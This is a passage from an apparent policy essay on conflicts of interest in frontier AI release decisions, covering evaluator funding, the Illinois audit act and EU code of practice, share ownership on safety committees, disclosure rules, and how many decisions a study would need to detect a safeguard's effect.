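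### Evaluators paid from a common pool

Gujarat's auditors reported pollution more accurately after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck their readings. AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators and negotiate terms with them in private. The evaluators pay for their work with a mixture of donations and company money, and their policies differ:

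- METR lives mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.
- Epoch AI's *Support Us* page discloses that xAI paid the research organization for model evaluations in 2025, and that Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.
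- AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing, has taken donations from former and non-executive employees of AI companies. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, adds that no donor provides most of its funding and that several AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Brundage co-founded AVERI, so he has an interest in the growth of auditing.

METR has the strictest policy on money of the three, but it still softened its approach to keep companies cooperating. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators across the field face the same pressure because they need access to the next model. A common fund would therefore end evaluators' financial dependence on companies, but they would still depend on them for access unless companies had to admit whichever evaluator the fund sent.

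Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund paid for by leading AI companies. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would change companies after a set period. The money looks sufficient, since Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several.

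Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund. The Forum is cautious about outside assessments, writing that they may help "in appropriate contexts." Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, regulators and business customers as possible payers, but they do not recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best.

A shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle than money. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized evaluation groups had only a few hundred people working on frontier AI, and many groups cover a single subject, such as biological risks or deception. A lottery among three qualified teams would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but a lottery with a wider pool could select people who don't understand the test. The shortage of clients could also compromise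 evaluators' independence. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees, and an evaluator with five equally large AI clients would get 20% from each.

AI models are easier to recheck than factory emissions in one way: emissions vary from day to day, but a company can store an exact copy of a model. A second team can then give it the same 200 tasks months later. If the company's staff had tested the model with weak tools, the second team would probably get a higher score. A fund could recheck a random fifth of tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay evaluators more when their results held up. This method works for checking scores, but not for checking the judgment that a risk is acceptable.

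### The Illinois audits and the EU code

Governments have started to require outside scrutiny, though not yet of this kind. Illinois was the first US state to mandate independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how signatories should assess and reduce the most serious risks.

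| | Illinois act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company followed its framework and the act's rules on it | The risks of the model itself |
| When | Every year from 2028 | For each model, with exceptions |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company |
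| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company |

The EU code's exceptions to outside evaluation are broad. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says a company can skip it if the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. The code's definition of independence also leaves unclear whether being paid for the evaluation makes an evaluator financially dependent. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

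The Illinois rules are more specific. Auditors must have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the company can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditors must describe any material departures from the company's framework, assess its internal controls and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

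Under these rules, a company could still hire the auditor it expected to be most lenient and replace a strict one the following year. The rules ban paying for a favorable result, but auditors can still hope to be rehired, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. Illinois also left out independent rechecks, as Gujarat's officials did when they adopted the reform. An auditor who invents results in Illinois at least risks being contradicted, because the state's attorney general can ask for the report.

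The audit would help with the score of 61.5% only if the company had made a precise promise. If its framework fixed the 60% threshold and the rules for faulty tasks, the auditor could report that the committee had ignored them. But the auditor might have no departure to report if the framework called for a holistic judgment of all the evidence, as OpenAI's does. The act could therefore have a perverse effect, since a company with a vague framework has less to fear from an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in New York, and $3 million for later ones.

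An outside evaluator under the EU code could test the model again before its release, an option the Illinois auditor did not have. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code should give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest protections. A second score of 66% would make it much harder to argue that the first was just over the threshold by chance.

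### Decision-makers without shares

Recusal works when enough qualified people remain. On an FDA committee, one cardiologist can replace another who steps aside. At an AI company, nearly everyone who understands the model well enough to judge it is likely to own shares, so recusal could leave the safety committee with almost no one. Brundage and colleagues found the same difficulty among potential auditors, many of whom have worked at AI companies. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Recent employees could answer narrow technical questions without leading an audit.

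AI companies could have their safety committees present evidence and answer questions, then leave the final decision to a few people without shares. Guideline panels already treat conflicted cardiologists this way. This form of recusal is probably the easiest for AI companies to adopt, because OpenAI and Anthropic say they already have directors or trustees with no financial stake. But these people mostly oversee decisions that executives have made. They would have to decide on releases themselves, often enough to become good at it.

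Insiders would still control much of what the directors heard. If the head of safety told them that eight of the 200 tasks were faulty, directors without technical training would have little basis for disagreeing, and she might believe it herself. The directors would need an outside committee or evaluator to tell them that the plan did not allow anyone to discard tasks.

Divestment would remove more of the conflict, but it is harder at AI companies than in government. Shares in a private company have no open market, which Brundage and colleagues mention as a problem for former employees who want to become auditors. OpenAI's employees have been able to sell at certain times, so a company could schedule sales for its decision-makers. But US tax law offers these decision-makers no equivalent of the certificate that lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax. They might also reinvest in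 a chipmaker or a rival AI company and so keep a stake in the industry's growth.

If final decision-makers are paid in cash from the start, they have no shares to sell. Paying ten people $3 million a year each in cash instead of shares would cost the company $30 million a year, which is little for a business worth hundreds of billions. But those ten people would lose the chance of a much larger gain. If only safety jobs paid in cash, researchers who wanted that gain would have a reason to work on model capabilities instead. The company might end up with safety leaders who care less about money, which would be welcome, or with less skilled ones. The National Institutes of Health saw no fall in scientific productivity after it banned outside consulting, but its scientists were not giving up shares that might multiply in value.

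A holding requirement is a weaker safeguard than divestment and could conflict with it. In the example of the six-week delay, the chance to sell soon after the release made the researcher less cautious. The worst arrangement is therefore to let decision-makers keep their shares until the release and sell immediately afterwards. A company should either have them sell as early as possible or, if it lets them keep the shares, require them to hold those shares for several years.

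### Disclosing what decision-makers own

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and has the weakest record of working. In the trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers gave similar ratings whether or not they knew about authors' conflicts of interest. Disclosure helped more when someone could act on it, as a party to a lawsuit can when the judge owns shares in the other side.

The Illinois General Assembly's ownership disclosure rule will reveal little about risk decisions. From January 2027, large privately owned developers must give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. For listed companies, the threshold is 50%. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a 5% stake was worth $19 billion, so a safety committee member with $4 million in shares, or even $1 billion, would not appear on the list.

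A more useful rule would require the company to tell the board what each member of the safety committee owns and roughly what share of their wealth it represents. The company could give the same information to its auditor and publish it in broad ranges to protect privacy. When the committee divided over the eight faulty tasks, the directors could see whether the members who wanted to discard them also had the most to gain. Such an overlap would not prove bias, since the longest-serving staff may own the most shares and also know the most about the tests. But nobody could investigate possible bias without a record of holdings.

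### How many decisions a test would need

Suppose a company adopts one of these safeguards and wants to know whether it worked. Before the change, its safety committee approved 90% of the models it considered, and afterwards it approves 70%. A real fall of that size could easily go unnoticed, because the number of decisions is so small. The number needed in each period is

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

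where a is the approval rate before (0.9), b is the rate after (0.7) and p is their average (0.8). The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The answer is about 62 decisions before the change and 62 after it. A company that made six major release decisions a year would need more than ten years on each side. For a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, it would need about 199 decisions in each period.

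If three such companies adopted the same safeguard at the same time, they could shorten this to about three and a half years before the change and the same after it. But the models, the tests and the law would also change over that time, and no company would remain without the safeguard for comparison. A before-and-after count of approvals is therefore unlikely ever to show conclusively whether the safeguard works.

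Having two groups judge the same cases would require fewer decisions. A company could give its evidence to a second panel whose members own no shares and who record their decision without knowing the insiders' decision. Suppose the insiders approved 90% of releases and the panel 70%, and the panel never approved a release that the insiders had rejected. About 39 decisions would then give the same chance of detecting the difference as 124 in the before-and-after count. The three companies together would make 39 decisions in a little over two years. This comparison would measure the gap between people with and without shares, not the effect of a particular rule, and it would not show which group was right.

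It would also help to ask each person to estimate the chance of a serious accident, as well as to answer yes or no. If a panel consistently answered 8% where insiders answered 2%, the difference would be visible even when both approved the release. Companies run many more tests than they make release decisions, so researchers could also check whether scores bunch just below the companies' own thresholds, as they did with p-values and pollution readings. Bunching would be a reason to examine the tests, though developers may sometimes have genuinely weakened a model's dangerous abilities until it passed.

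The second panel could start by reviewing past decisions, using files that don't reveal the outcome. Companies that sign the EU code must already keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could commission this review without waiting for new releases.
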